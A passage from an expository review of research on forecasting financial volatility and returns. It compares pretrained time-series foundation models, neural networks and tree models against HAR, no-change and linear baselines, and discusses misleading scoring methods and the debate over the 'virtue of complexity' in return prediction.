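| Chronos-Bolt, larger version | 1.065 | 1.088 | 1.180 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 |
| LSTM trained on each asset | 1.047 | 1.224 | 1.196 |

Only TTM beat Log-HAR at every horizon, by 1–2%. It is the smallest of the nine, with fewer than a million weights. When Brini corrected the average level of every model's forecasts, TTM's advantage disappeared at one and five days but remained at 22. An investor who uses the forecasts to keep risk constant would gain about 2 basis points a year by switching from Log-HAR to TTM, before trading costs. A perfect forecast of the next day's variance would be worth 46 basis points.

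The models' ranking depends on how their errors are scored. TimesFM 2.5 had a lower squared error than Log-HAR at all three horizons, by about 2% at one day and 5% at 22 days, but its forecasts were too low on average, which QLIKE penalizes. Giving Sundial the logarithm of volatility also helped. Sundial then beat Log-HAR one day ahead on 47 of the 50 assets, though it still lost at the longer horizons. Brini did not test newer models such as Chronos-2 and TimesFM 3.0.

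Other tests from 2026 also found simple models hard to beat. Yilin Zhong, Yuqi Fu and Sixuan Zhu tested foundation models on 5,000 Chinese stocks. Upadhyay (2026) reports in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* that the models they tested, including some trained further on the data, did not beat simple volatility benchmarks.

Upadhyay's own test shows that an apparent success can come from how the researcher prepares the input. One foundation model, Moirai 2.0, forecast the volatility of two US index futures five minutes ahead with a QLIKE 2–3% lower than HAR's. But Upadhyay had first divided the returns by a moving average of recent volatility. That moving average alone, used as the forecast, had a QLIKE 3–5% lower than HAR's, so the network had made the forecast slightly worse.

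HAR is not always the best simple model either. Kılıç (2026), in *Linear and nonlinear econometric models against machine learning models*, compared it with several related econometric models, neural networks and boosted trees on the S&P 500 and 40 stocks. One day ahead, the best model was a version of HAR whose coefficients switch between hidden market states, such as calm and turbulent. At 22 days, it was usually a model designed for shocks that fade very slowly. The machine-learning methods sometimes beat plain HAR but not the best of these econometric models, even with additional data on the economy and investor sentiment. Because the switching model is nonlinear, the advantage comes from fitting the known behaviour of volatility rather than from linearity.

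Some studies favour the more flexible methods. Kim Christensen, Mathias Siggaard and Bezirgen Veliyev reported in 2023 that neural networks with the same inputs as HAR had about 5% lower squared error than HAR when forecasting one day ahead. Brini trained similar networks on each asset and could not reproduce this gain. Neither a shorter training sample nor a different stopping rule explained the whole difference. Goel, Pasricha and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Time-Series AI Model for Realized Volatility Forecasting*, found that TimesFM became competitive with HAR after further training on volatility data, but such training did not consistently improve the two models Brini tried. *Regime-aware financial volatility forecasting via in-context learning* (2026) describes a method that gives a pretrained model past examples from similar market conditions. Its overall error was lower than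 HAR's, mainly because it was more accurate in turbulent periods, while HAR was more accurate in calm ones.

### What else differs between the targets

Volatility has a strong signal that traders do not remove, and simple models still predict it well, so a good result for a linear baseline is not by itself evidence that competition has weakened a signal. A network can do better only if the series has predictable structure that the simple model misses and enough data to learn it. Three averages of past volatility already capture most of what it can contribute to a forecast of tomorrow's volatility, so a network has little to add. Past returns may contain more complicated patterns, but these are faint and take far more data to learn. Deep learning had a clear advantage on funding spreads, which have large, recurring jumps at quarter-end.

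Returns are also harder to forecast because they are changes in price, while realized volatility and funding spreads are levels, which are easier to forecast if they move slowly. This explains only part of the gap. If volatility has a correlation of 0.7 from one day to the next and a model explains 52% of the variance in its level, the same forecasts explain about 20% of the variance in its daily changes. That is still far more than anyone explains for daily returns. Wan and colleagues also used changes for both of their targets, and volume was still much more predictable.

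Shocks to prices also last longer. A company that wins a large contract is worth more from then on, so its share price need not fall back, whereas a burst of volume or volatility usually fades. Even without forecasters, prices would lack some of the reversals that make volume and volatility predictable. But permanent shocks alone would not make returns unpredictable. If nobody traded quickly on the news of the contract, the price might take weeks to reach its new level, and a forecaster could predict the rest of the rise. Competition among traders removes most of that delay.

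Volatility is also easier to measure than the expected return, which makes it easier to learn. A US trading day contains 78 five-minute returns, enough to estimate that day's volatility with a standard error of about 8% if volatility is steady within the day. More frequent data do not improve estimates of the expected return in the same way, as Robert Merton pointed out in 1980, because the average return over a period depends only on the first and last prices. If a share rises by 4 basis points a day on average, with a daily standard deviation of 100, the average takes about ten years to reach twice its standard error, whether the researcher records the price every day or every second.

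## Tests of neural forecasters on returns

Economists found the no-change forecast hard to beat long before they had neural networks. In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff compared this forecast, which predicts that an exchange rate will stay where it is, with the leading economic models, which explain a currency's value by money supplies, interest rates, national income and trade balances. They estimated each model on the data up to a given month, forecast the dollar's value against the German mark, the British pound and the Japanese yen up to twelve months ahead, then repeated this with one more month of data. They gave the models the actual later values of the money supplies and interest rates, which a real forecaster would not have known. None of the models reliably beat the no-change forecast.

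Major currencies had floated freely for less than ten years at the time, so estimation error may explain part of the failure. More data and better models could in principle have changed the result.

### Linear models and transformers on standard datasets

The no-change forecast, which repeats the last value, did just as well against a recent generation of neural networks. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared five transformers with this forecast, DLinear and two other very simple linear models on nine public datasets, most of them strongly seasonal. The table shows the average squared error over the next 96 values, on standardised data.

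| Dataset | DLinear | Best transformer | Repeat the last value |
|--|--|--|--|
| Electricity use, hourly | 0.140 | 0.193 | 1.588 |
| Road traffic, hourly | 0.410 | 0.587 | 2.723 |
| Weather, every 10 minutes | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.259 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.081 |

Repeating the last value forecasts electricity and traffic very poorly because it misses the daily cycle. On exchange rates, it tied with DLinear and had a 45% lower error than the best transformer. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the transformers had fitted sudden changes in the training data and so predicted trends that did not continue. Repeating the last value also came fairly close to the best transformer on the weather data, which traders do not influence.

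DLinear did beat the copying rule on exchange rates over the longest horizon, 720 days, with an error of 0.643 against 0.823. But the whole dataset covers only 7,588 days, so the test period can fit very few non-overlapping forecasts of that length.

The linear models also won on electricity and traffic because the early transformers were poor forecasters, but better networks soon beat the linear models on seasonal data. Later in 2022, Yuqi Nie and colleagues introduced PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short segments instead of single values. Its errors were 0.129 on electricity and 0.360 on traffic, both lower than DLinear's. Nie and colleagues left the exchange-rate data out of their main comparison because repeating the last value does so well there. Foundation models have since beaten the seasonal naive forecast and fitted statistical models on broad public benchmarks.

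Newer models have not made the same progress on currencies. Upadhyay, Kamil Konat and Grzegorz Sarwas found in 2026 that four pretrained models did not outperform the no-change forecast on 19 bond and currency instruments.

### A blind test on index futures

The most careful test of this kind is Upadhyay's own November 2026 study of futures on the Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 share indices. These futures are among the most heavily traded in the world, so if trading removes signal, very little should remain in them. The study tested five foundation models zero-shot: Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex. Each model received the last 400 one-minute observations and forecast the return over the next 5, 30, 60 or 120 minutes.

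Foundation models might fail on returns only because they receive the data in an unsuitable form. Upadhyay therefore tried four kinds of input:

- the prices themselves
- one-minute log returns
- one-minute returns divided by a moving average of recent volatility
- returns on a "volume clock", which advances each time traders have exchanged a fixed number of contracts

Five models, four inputs, four horizons and two markets make 160 combinations. The score is the model's total absolute error divided by that of the no-change forecast:

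$$\frac{\sum |y - f|}{\sum |y|}$$

Here $y$ is the actual return and $f$ is the forecast, so values below 1 favour the model. To pass, a combination needed a ratio of 0.995 or less and a 95% confidence interval entirely below 1.

Upadhyay fixed the models, scores and passing thresholds in advance, made all development choices on data from before 2025, and opened the blind test set once. The test set covered January 2025 to spring 2026, with 333 trading days for the Nasdaq contract and 316 for the S&P contract.

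All 160 combinations failed, with confidence intervals entirely above 1, so the models did measurably worse than a forecast of no change.

| Input | Error relative to no-change |
|--|--|
| Prices | 1.019 to 1.145 |
| Returns, with or without volatility scaling | 1.007 to 2.07 |
| Volume clock | 1.07 to 139 |

The enormous errors on the volume clock are weak evidence about foundation models in general, because the models had to forecast hundreds of steps ahead to cover two hours, far more than they were built for.

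Upadhyay also fitted a ridge regression to each of the two return inputs. These regressions had error ratios between 0.994 and 1.002, so they hardly beat the no-change forecast either, but none of the 80 foundation-model forecasts from the same inputs was more accurate. This suggests that the regressions did better mainly because they added less error to the no-change forecast.

Most of the excess error came from forecasts that were too large. In an exploratory check on the development data, Upadhyay multiplied each return-based forecast by the constant that worked best in hindsight, and the error ratios fell to between 0.9965 and 1.002. When random signs replaced the real ones, leaving no direction to predict, the models still forecast moves of about the same size, whereas well-scaled forecasts would have become almost flat.

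Some of these models were released during 2025, so their training data may include part of the blind period. Any such overlap should have helped them, but they still failed. A second test on 39 days in September and October 2026, after every model's release, gave the same result in all 120 combinations without the volume clock. However, the combinations are far from independent, because the two indices share many companies and usually move together, and the forecasts cover overlapping hours of the same days.

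### Whether the test could have found a signal

To check that the test could detect a real signal, Upadhyay also ran it on artificial series with a planted pattern. These series kept the sizes of the real one-minute returns but gave each return the same sign as the one before it with a chosen probability, such as 70% or 80%. A forecaster counted as detecting the pattern if it had a lower absolute error than the no-change forecast, a significantly lower squared error, and a significant rank correlation with the outcomes. The table shows in how many of 11 artificial series each forecaster detected the pattern.

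| Market and horizon | Chance of repeating the sign | Forecaster who knows the rule | Ridge | TiRex | Chronos-2 |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Nasdaq, 5 minutes | 70% | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Nasdaq, 5 minutes | 80% | 11 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| S&P, 5 minutes | 80% | 11 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Nasdaq, 30 minutes | 80% | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison favours ridge, because Upadhyay had fitted it to other series generated by the same rule, while the foundation models received only the 400 returns as input. Still, those returns contain plenty of evidence that signs tend to repeat. If signs were random, about half would repeat, and 80% is 12 standard errors above that.

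The foundation models picked up part of the strongest pattern. At 5 minutes, their forecasts had rank correlations of 0.19 to 0.29 with the outcomes, compared with 0.33 to 0.36 for the forecaster that was given the rule. The models often failed the detection test only because their improvement in squared error was not statistically significant. At 30 minutes, the correlation for TiRex and Chronos-2 fell to about 0.03, and their forecasts became less accurate than a no-change forecast.

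Some of that fall is unavoidable. If signs repeat 80% of the time, the expected sign $k$ minutes ahead is $0.6^k$ times the current one. These expectations add up to at most

$$0.6 + 0.6^2 + 0.6^3 + \dots = 1.5$$

typical one-minute moves, however long the horizon, while the noise keeps growing. If all one-minute moves were equally large, the best possible forecast would have a correlation of 0.38 with the 5-minute return and 0.14 with the 30-minute return. The forecaster who knew the rule came close to both values, so the foundation models lost much more at 30 minutes than they had to.

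In the same check, even the forecaster given the rule rarely passed when signs repeated less than about 60% of the time. By the same simplified calculation, a 60% chance of repetition gives an R² of about 0.9% at 5 minutes, which is already high for short-horizon returns. The pass mark, a 0.5% cut in absolute error, also requires an R² of about 1% if returns are normally distributed. The test therefore rules out strong signals that the models could use, but not weak ones of the size the theory predicts.

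### Scores that suggest skill where there is none

Upadhyay also scored the same forecasts in other common ways, including by the correlation between forecast and actual prices. On the development data, this correlation was above 0.9996 for every model, but the no-change forecast scored even higher, at 0.99991 for the Nasdaq contract at 30 minutes. Sitaula and Opitz found that daily prices produce similarly misleading scores, and the problem is worse over minutes because prices move even less.

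A less obvious mistake is to measure rank correlations within a day. Some researchers forecast a single asset at several times of day, rank the day's forecasts, and compare them with the ranked returns. On this measure, Kronos-small, a model pretrained on market data, scored 0.188 for the Nasdaq contract at 30 minutes, which would be outstanding if it reflected forecasting skill. But a trivial rule that always predicts that the price will revert to its average over the last 400 minutes scored 0.348 at 30 minutes and 0.604 at 120 minutes. When Upadhyay ranked the forecasts from all days together, the rule's correlations were slightly negative, at −0.026 and −0.042.

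To see where the false skill comes from, suppose a price starts the day at 100 and moves up or down by 1 in the morning and again in the afternoon, each time by a coin toss. The rule always forecasts that the price will go back to 100, so its forecast for the morning is no change.

| Morning move | Afternoon forecast | Afternoon move | Ranking of the two forecasts |
|--|--|--|--|
| +1 | −1 | −1 | Correct |
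| +1 | −1 | +1 | The two returns tie |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | Correct |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | The two returns tie |

The ranking is never wrong, even though nobody can predict a coin toss. After a rise in the morning, the rule lowers its afternoon forecast, so the morning automatically has both the higher forecast and a high return. The ranking appears to show predictive skill only because the later forecast depends on the earlier result.

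Upadhyay proves that a rule of this kind has a positive expected covariance within a day even when prices follow a random walk. For forecasts one step ahead at $n$ times a day, this covariance is $\sigma^2 (n-1)/(2n)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each step. With $n = 2$ and moves of 1, as in the example, it is 0.25. Giving random signs to the real Nasdaq returns reproduced about 95% of the rule's score. Kronos-small's forecasts had a correlation of 0.86 with the rule's, which explains why the model also appeared skilful.

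The information coefficient across stocks avoids this mistake because it compares different assets at the same moment, so every forecast is made before any of the outcomes are known.

### What the futures test leaves open

A model can have a larger error than the no-change forecast and still be profitable, because a trader may use only the sign of its forecasts. Upadhyay calculated the average gain from buying or selling on each forecast and closing the position at the end of the horizon. The upper end of the gain's 95% confidence interval was above trading costs in 60% of the Nasdaq combinations and 29% of the S&P ones. The highest was 13.1 index points per trade, against a cost of 0.85 points. A profitable edge is therefore possible, but the data contain little evidence of one, because only 7 of the 160 combinations had a gain significantly above zero before costs, about as many as chance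 would produce.

One daily signal looked more promising. Kronos-small's forecasts of the next day's Nasdaq return had a rank correlation of 0.116 with the outcomes in the blind period (p = 0.015), close to the 0.133 in the development data. Trading one small contract on the sign of these forecasts earned $4,682 after costs, while holding the contract would have earned $13,587. In the next test period, from May to October 2026, the Nasdaq correlation was −0.008. The S&P forecasts passed both the statistical and the trading test in their later period after failing in the earlier one. Upadhyay reports this result but does not count it as a success because it was one of several secondary checks.

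The advance plan is weaker evidence than a public registration because Upadhyay logged it on a local computer, not with a third party, and did not keep the earlier versions. The data-preparation scripts had also printed the average and standard deviation of the blind returns before Upadhyay finalized the plan. These lapses would be more worrying if the study had found a profitable model. A separate AI agent recalculated the main results from the saved forecasts and found no critical error.

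The test also covers only two closely related contracts, and Kronos is the only model that received further training. It uses no data on whether buyers or sellers started each trade, and such data might contain a signal that prices and volumes do not.

### Small gains on five stocks

Pretrained models seem to do better in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Franklin, 2026). The paper compares six pretrained models, used zero-shot, with five neural networks trained separately on each stock. Each model forecasts daily returns on Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and Meta shares for the next 20 trading days from the previous 512, in ten test windows between August 2024 and February 2026. A pretrained model had the lowest error in 8 of 10 cases, counting each stock's simple and log returns as separate tasks.

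In 6 of the 10 tasks, the model with the lowest error still did worse than a forecast of zero return. Noguer i Alonso and Franklin report ten significance tests, and only two favour a model over that forecast (Chronos on Amazon and Moirai 2.0 on Google, both with p = 0.042). They did not correct the p-values for the number of tests, and they describe the gains as small and sparse.

The ranking is also doubtful. If every model forecasts the same stock on the same days, the no-change forecast should have the same error in every comparison. But the reported errors and skill scores imply different no-change errors for different models, for example on Apple's log returns.

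| Model | Average error | Improvement on no-change | Implied no-change error |
|--|--|--|--|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.040% | −2.9% | 1.011% |
| Chronos | 1.208% | +0.5% | 1.214% |
| Regression on the previous day's return | 1.212% | +0.2% | 1.214% |
| iTransformer, trained on Apple only | 1.226% | −0.9% | 1.214% |

TimesFM ranked first on this task, although it did worse than the no-change forecast and Chronos did not. The most likely explanation is that TimesFM was scored on calmer days, when every forecast has smaller errors.

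The result for Google is implausible for a different reason. Moirai 2.0 reportedly cut the absolute error by 23%, which would mean an R² of about 40% if returns are normally distributed. Nobody has found an R² close to that in the daily returns of a large US company, so an error in the calculation is more likely than a signal. The one-variable linear regression stayed within half a percent of the no-change forecast on all five stocks, as one would expect from such returns.

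In a smaller test on Microsoft shares, Kourntidis's thesis compared TimesFM, Chronos and Sundial with a no-change forecast and a conventional statistical model, using 2,400 forecasts. The two simple methods were the most accurate for prices over short horizons.

### Kronos, a model pretrained on market data

General foundation models train on very little financial data, often less than 1% of the total, so their failures might come from learning the wrong patterns. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained Kronos, a family of models, only on market data, using 12 billion records from more than 45 exchanges. Each record contains the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices for a period, and the trading volume. Kronos converts each record into one of about a million codes and learns to predict the next code, much as a language model predicts the next word.

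Its headline result is a RankIC (the rank version of the information coefficient) 93% higher than that of the best general foundation model and 87% higher than that of the best network trained for the task, though the values being compared are very small. The table shows the averages across markets and the results of a simulated investment in Chinese shares.

| Model | RankIC, price path | RankIC, returns | Annual return above the index |
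|--|--|--|--|
| Kronos, largest version | 0.0267 | 0.0675 | 20.8% |
| TimesNet | 0.0143 | 0.0389 | 10.4% |
| Time-MoE | 0.0138 | 0.0468 | 11.5% |
| DLinear | 0.0094 | 0.0423 | 5.2% |
| Moirai, large version | 0.0005 | 0.0527 | 15.8% |
| Moment, large version | −0.0014 | 0.0448 | 16.8% |

The headline figures are for the price path, where Shi and colleagues correlate predicted and actual prices across the steps of each forecast. Upadhyay found in simulations that this score averages zero on a random walk, so it avoids the flaw of rankings within a day. But it can't be used to compare a model with the no-change forecast, because that forecast's path is flat and has no correlation with anything. Shi and colleagues did not include the no-change forecast among their 25 baselines.

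For returns, Kronos's lead over the best general model, a smaller version of Moirai, shrinks to 27%. Among the eight models that Shi and colleagues trained for the task, DLinear, a linear model, scored highest, slightly ahead of the seven neural networks.

The investment results are weak evidence of forecasting skill. Forecasts from Moment and Moirai had almost no correlation with price paths, yet portfolios based on them still beat the index by about 16% a year. Each portfolio weighted its shares equally, while the index gives more weight to large companies, so strong returns from smaller companies would lift all such portfolios. The test also covered at most about a year, since it began in July 2024 and the paper appeared about a year later. Kronos's ratio of excess return to risk was 1.65, only 0.28 above Moment's, and the standard error over one year is about 1.

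Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. *KiT* (2026), which introduces a rival model, tested the middle-sized version of Kronos on Chinese shares, US shares and cryptocurrencies from January to April 2026. Kronos's average information coefficient for price series was 0.009, compared with 0.0435 in the original paper. Traders could have weakened the signal by trading on it after the model became public, but the two tests also covered different markets and periods. The developers of a competing model also have little reason to show Kronos at its best.

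Upadhyay found that Kronos-small's error on Nasdaq futures at 30 minutes was 72% larger than that of the no-change forecast. Its forecasts varied about one and a half times as much as the actual returns. Training the same design from scratch on Nasdaq data reduced the excess error to about 10%, while further training of the pretrained model increased it to 99%. Pretraining on financial data looks more useful for ranking many stocks. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) found in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* that it brought foundation models closer to strong conventional methods on this task, before trading costs.

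### What a credible test needs

- The researcher scores returns instead of price levels, and compares every model with the no-change forecast and a fitted linear baseline on the same days.
- The test data come from after the release of any pretrained model.
- A third party holds a dated plan that fixes the models, scores and pass marks before anyone sees the test results.
- The significance tests allow for every model, input and horizon that the researcher tried.
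- The researcher repeats the scoring on returns with random signs, where any apparent skill must be false.
- Planted signals, including some with an R² well below 1%, show how weak a pattern the test could detect.
- Any claim of profit subtracts trading costs and compares the result with simply holding the asset.

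## Backtests in which complex models beat linear ones

The foundation models that failed on index futures received only price histories and forecast two closely related contracts. Neural networks have looked much better when researchers gave them hundreds of facts about each company and had them rank thousands of shares.

### Networks with 920 predictors

*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018; published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2020), which became a standard reference for the field, compared 13 methods on almost 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016. It used 94 characteristics of each company, such as its size and recent return, both alone and multiplied by each of eight economic series, such as the Treasury-bill rate. The multiplication let each characteristic's effect change with the state of the economy. With 74 industry labels, this gives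 94 × 9 + 74 = 920 predictors.

Every model forecast each stock's return over the next month. Gu and colleagues first trained the models on 1957–1974 and chose their settings on 1975–1986. They scored forecasts for 1987–2016, refitting the models once a year on a training sample that grew each time. The Sharpe ratios in the table are for portfolios that buy the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and short the tenth with the lowest. Larger companies had larger weights, and the returns are before trading costs.

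| Model | R², all stocks | R², 1,000 largest | Sharpe ratio |
|--|--|--|--|
| Linear regression, 920 predictors | −3.46% | −11.28% | |
| Linear regression, 3 predictors | 0.16% | 0.31% | 0.61 |
| Elastic net | 0.11% | 0.25% | 0.39 |
| Principal components regression | 0.26% | 0.06% | 0.88 |
| Random forest | 0.33% | 0.63% | 0.98 |
| Boosted trees | 0.34% | 0.52% | 0.81 |
| Network, 1 hidden layer | 0.33% | 0.49% | 1.17 |
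| Network, 3 hidden layers | 0.40% | 0.70% | 1.20 |
| Network, 4 hidden layers | 0.39% | 0.67% | 1.35 |
| Network, 5 hidden layers | 0.36% | 0.64% | 1.15 |

Ordinary regression on all 920 predictors did far worse than a forecast of zero, as one would expect with so many coefficients to estimate. The elastic net and principal components regression both brought the R² above zero. The elastic net penalises large coefficients and drops many predictors. Principal components regression first condenses the predictors into a few weighted sums, which averages out some of their noise.

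Trees and networks probably gained their advantage from interactions between predictors. For example, a fall in price last month might predict a rebound in small companies but not in large ones, which a weighted sum of size and past return cannot represent. When Gu and colleagues let each predictor have a curved effect but allowed no new interactions, R² was only 0.19%. In simulated data, linear methods did best when the predictors had separate, linear effects, and trees and networks did best when the predictors interacted.

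The networks' lead is less certain than the table suggests. Networks with two to five hidden layers were significantly more accurate than the three-predictor regression in individual tests, but not after a strict correction for 12 comparisons. The one-layer network was not significantly more accurate even without the correction, and no network was significantly more accurate than principal components regression. At the yearly horizon, principal components regression had an R² of 3.08%, compared with 2.64% for the one-layer network and 3.60% for the four-layer one.

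The neural networks' accuracy peaked at three hidden layers, and the trees were small too, averaging fewer than six end points. Gu and colleagues attribute this to having less data and a much weaker signal than fields where deep networks do well, such as image recognition. The panel has millions of observations, but the first training period covers only 216 months, and stocks move together within each month.

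These R² values use a forecast of zero as the benchmark, so part of them may come from predicting that stocks rise on average. If large companies' stocks return 0.6% a month above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 10%, forecasting 0.6% for every stock every month gives an R² of about 0.36%. Each stock's own past average is a much weaker benchmark than zero, and against it the three-predictor regression would have an R² of 3.74%. The long-short portfolios are better evidence of skill at choosing stocks, because a forecast that is the same for every stock gives no basis for deciding which to buy and which to short.

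### How an R² of 0.4% can pay

Suppose monthly stock returns have a standard deviation of 15%. With an R² of 0.4%, well-scaled forecasts have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.004} \times 15\%$, or 0.95%. If the forecasts are normally distributed, those in the top tenth average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and those in the bottom tenth 1.75 below it. The expected gap between the two groups is then

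$$2 \times 1.75 \times 0.95\% \approx 3.3\% \text{ a month}$$

The four-layer network's portfolio earned 3.33% a month before costs when every stock had the same weight.

An investor who bought one stock would hardly notice a forecast of this quality, because the noise is about 16 times as large as the signal. But there were more than 6,200 stocks in an average month, so each side of the portfolio held about 620. If the noise were independent across stocks, the portfolio's monthly standard deviation would be about 0.85% and its annual Sharpe ratio almost 14.

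The actual ratio was 2.45, which implies a monthly standard deviation of 4.7%. Stocks with similar forecasts often share other features and rise or fall together, so holding more of them cancels only part of the noise. When Gu and colleagues left out the smallest companies, the ratio fell to 1.69.

A forecaster of a single index cannot spread the noise in this way. If $SR$ is the monthly Sharpe ratio of holding the index, an investor who adjusts the holding to the forecasts can reach

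$$SR^* = \sqrt{\frac{SR^2 + R^2}{1 - R^2}}$$

Gu and colleagues combined the three-layer network's stock forecasts into a forecast of the S&P 500, which had a monthly R² of 1.80%. By the formula relating R² to the Sharpe ratio, this would raise the annual Sharpe ratio from 0.51 to about 0.7, and a simulated timing strategy reached 0.77. A Sharpe ratio estimated from 30 years of returns has a standard error of about 0.18, so this gain is much weaker evidence than the results for thousands of stocks.

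### Thousands of parameters and 12 months of data

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argue in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and that a model can do better with more parameters than observations. In an earlier discussion-paper version, they state that both R² and the Sharpe ratio generally rise with the number of parameters, even when the model has little protection against overfitting.

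In one backtest, a model with 12,000 parameters forecasts the US stock market's next monthly return after training on only 12 months of data. It starts from 15 predictors, including the market's dividend-price ratio and its latest return. The model computes thousands of randomly weighted sums of these predictors and takes the sine and cosine of each sum. It then uses linear regression to predict the return from these values. This amounts to a neural network with one hidden layer in which training adjusts only the output weights.

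Infinitely many sets of 12,000 coefficients fit 12 returns perfectly. The regression uses the set with the smallest sum of squares, which can keep a perfect fit from producing wild forecasts. Suppose the training data contain only one month, with a return of 1% and each of $P$ features equal to +1. The smallest coefficients that fit this return are $1/P$ percent each. In a new month, the forecast depends on how many features equal +1 again.

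| Features | Forecast if all features match | Typical size of forecast if signs are random |
|--|--|--|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |

A very large model can outperform a smaller one for two main reasons. First, with one feature, the model makes a large forecast even for a month that has nothing in common with the training month, but with 10,000 features that forecast is close to zero, and the model still fits the training data perfectly. Second, more features can represent a more complicated relationship.

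In the example, the forecast is the past return multiplied by a measure of similarity between the two months. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, uses this property to argue that the model learned almost nothing from its 12 months of data. With more parameters than observations, each forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in the training window. The weights depend only on the predictors. For a very large number of random features, the similarity between the current predictors $x_t$ and those $k$ months earlier is approximately

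$$\exp\left(-2\,\lVert x_t - x_{t-k}\rVert^2\right)$$

The similarity between two months equals 1 when their predictors are identical, 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 1. With decades of data, such a model could find earlier periods with similar conditions and base its forecast on the returns that followed. In a 12-month window, the most similar month is usually the latest one, because the dividend-price ratio and most of the other predictors change slowly. The model therefore gives recent returns the most weight and follows a momentum strategy, buying after the market has risen. When the predictors become volatile, the distances between months grow and the model's positions shrink.

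Nagel built a simple rule with the same two properties:

$$\text{position} = \frac{0.05}{\sigma_x^2}\sum_{k=0}^{11}\frac{12-k}{78}\,r_{t-k}$$

Here $\sigma_x^2$ is the average variance of the predictors over the past year. The weights fall steadily from 12/78 on the latest return to 1/78 on the oldest. The table compares the information ratios of this rule and the 12,000-parameter model. The information ratio is the average return not explained by market exposure, divided by the standard deviation of that unexplained return.

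| Data | 12,000 parameters | Simple rule |
|--|--|--|
| Actual | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Returns altered so that they tend to reverse | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| Predictors with the signs of their changes flipped at random | 0.23 | 0.39 |

In the altered returns, a rise tends to precede a fall, so a model that learned from its training data should have stopped following momentum. The large model kept following it and lost money. Flipping the signs of the predictors' changes removes most of the information they could contain about returns but keeps their slow movement and changing volatility. The large model did almost as well with these scrambled predictors as with the real ones.

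The simple rule also accounts for about two thirds of the large model's unexplained return, and the remaining third is not statistically significant. Nearly all of the gains came before 1980. The discussion paper attributes much of the model's success to a "remarkable ability to predict recessions", but Nagel argues that the model reduces its positions whenever its predictors become volatile, which often happens around recessions.

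Nagel also summarises objections from other economists. Jonathan Berk pointed out in 2023 that the reported Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 random sets of features, so no investor could have earned them by trading on one set. Daniel Buncic found in 2025 that larger models no longer do better if one averages the forecasts before measuring their performance. Bryan Kelly and Semyon Malamud replied that an average of many small models is itself a complex model. This is a fair point, but it implies that the number of features is a poor measure of complexity. Hasan Fallahgoul derived limits on learning which imply that 12 months are far too few to learn such a complicated relationship.

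Kelly and Malamud also tested the model on artificial predictors that moved as slowly as the real ones, and its success disappeared. Nagel objects that their artificial predictors had constant volatility, so the model could no longer shrink its positions in volatile periods. Nagel's own scrambled predictors kept the changes in volatility, and the model still succeeded. This is strong evidence that the model's gains did not depend on learning how the predictors relate to future returns.

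This criticism does not refute the argument that adding parameters can improve forecasts. Nagel called the apparent virtue of complexity "an illusion" in a June 2025 draft, but in the August version he claims only that this backtest fails to demonstrate it. Large models can still beat small ones if they have enough data and a suitable penalty. Antoine Didisheim, Shikun Ke, Kelly and Malamud applied random features to individual stocks and obtained higher Sharpe ratios with 360 months of training data than with 12, as one would expect from a model that learns. In the market-timing test, longer training windows made the results worse.

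Kelly and Malamud have since made a different argument with Chen. They fit ridge regressions with 100 to 20,000 random features and use the results to estimate how much predictability the models miss. Their large lower bound on that predictability does not require the models to forecast well, so Nagel's criticism of the trading strategy does not refute it. But the bound also gives investors no reason to expect a profit from a larger model.

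### Daily returns and pretrained models

Rahimikia and colleagues ran a much larger test of neural networks against simpler models. The November 2026 version of their study covers daily returns from 94 countries and regions from 1990 to 2023. Each model forecast a stock's next-day return from its last 5, 21, 252 or 512 daily returns. The main test covers 18 million forecasts for about 10,000 US stocks priced at $5 or more, from 2001 to 2023. The researchers refitted or retrained every model except the zero-shot ones each year, using only past data.

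The table shows annual Sharpe ratios before trading costs. Each portfolio put half its money into the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short an equal amount of the lowest tenth, weighting stocks equally within each group. CatBoost is a boosted-tree model. The linear regression limits the influence of extreme returns.

| Model | 5 days | 21 days | 252 days | 512 days |
|--|--|--|--|--|
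| CatBoost | 5.70 | 6.72 | 6.72 | 6.39 |
| Linear regression | 4.82 | 4.85 | 4.87 | 4.82 |
| Principal components regression | 3.57 | 3.54 | 3.48 | 3.90 |
| Network with 32 hidden units | 4.73 | 4.58 | 4.57 | 4.32 |
| Chronos, zero-shot | −3.99 | −2.52 | 1.30 | 2.92 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned on returns | −0.80 | −0.25 | 0.07 | −0.32 |
| Chronos design, trained only on US returns | −0.07 | 2.56 | 4.89 | 5.42 |
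| TimesFM design, trained on global returns and company data | −2.36 | 1.52 | 6.66 | 7.62 |

CatBoost had an R² between −0.25% and −0.03% and got the direction right about 51% of the time. Linear regression got the direction right slightly more often, about 52% of the time, but had a worse R². Linear regression also had a higher Sharpe ratio than the small network at every input length. The more complex tree model therefore improved on linear regression, but the small network did not.

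Linear regression did about as well with five past returns as with 512, so most of the linear pattern must lie in the latest week. Daily returns tend to reverse, but Rahimikia and colleagues suggest that the zero-shot models extrapolated recent moves. The models' rankings from short histories contained information but were backwards. A trader could have profited by reversing them, but only if they had known in advance to do so.

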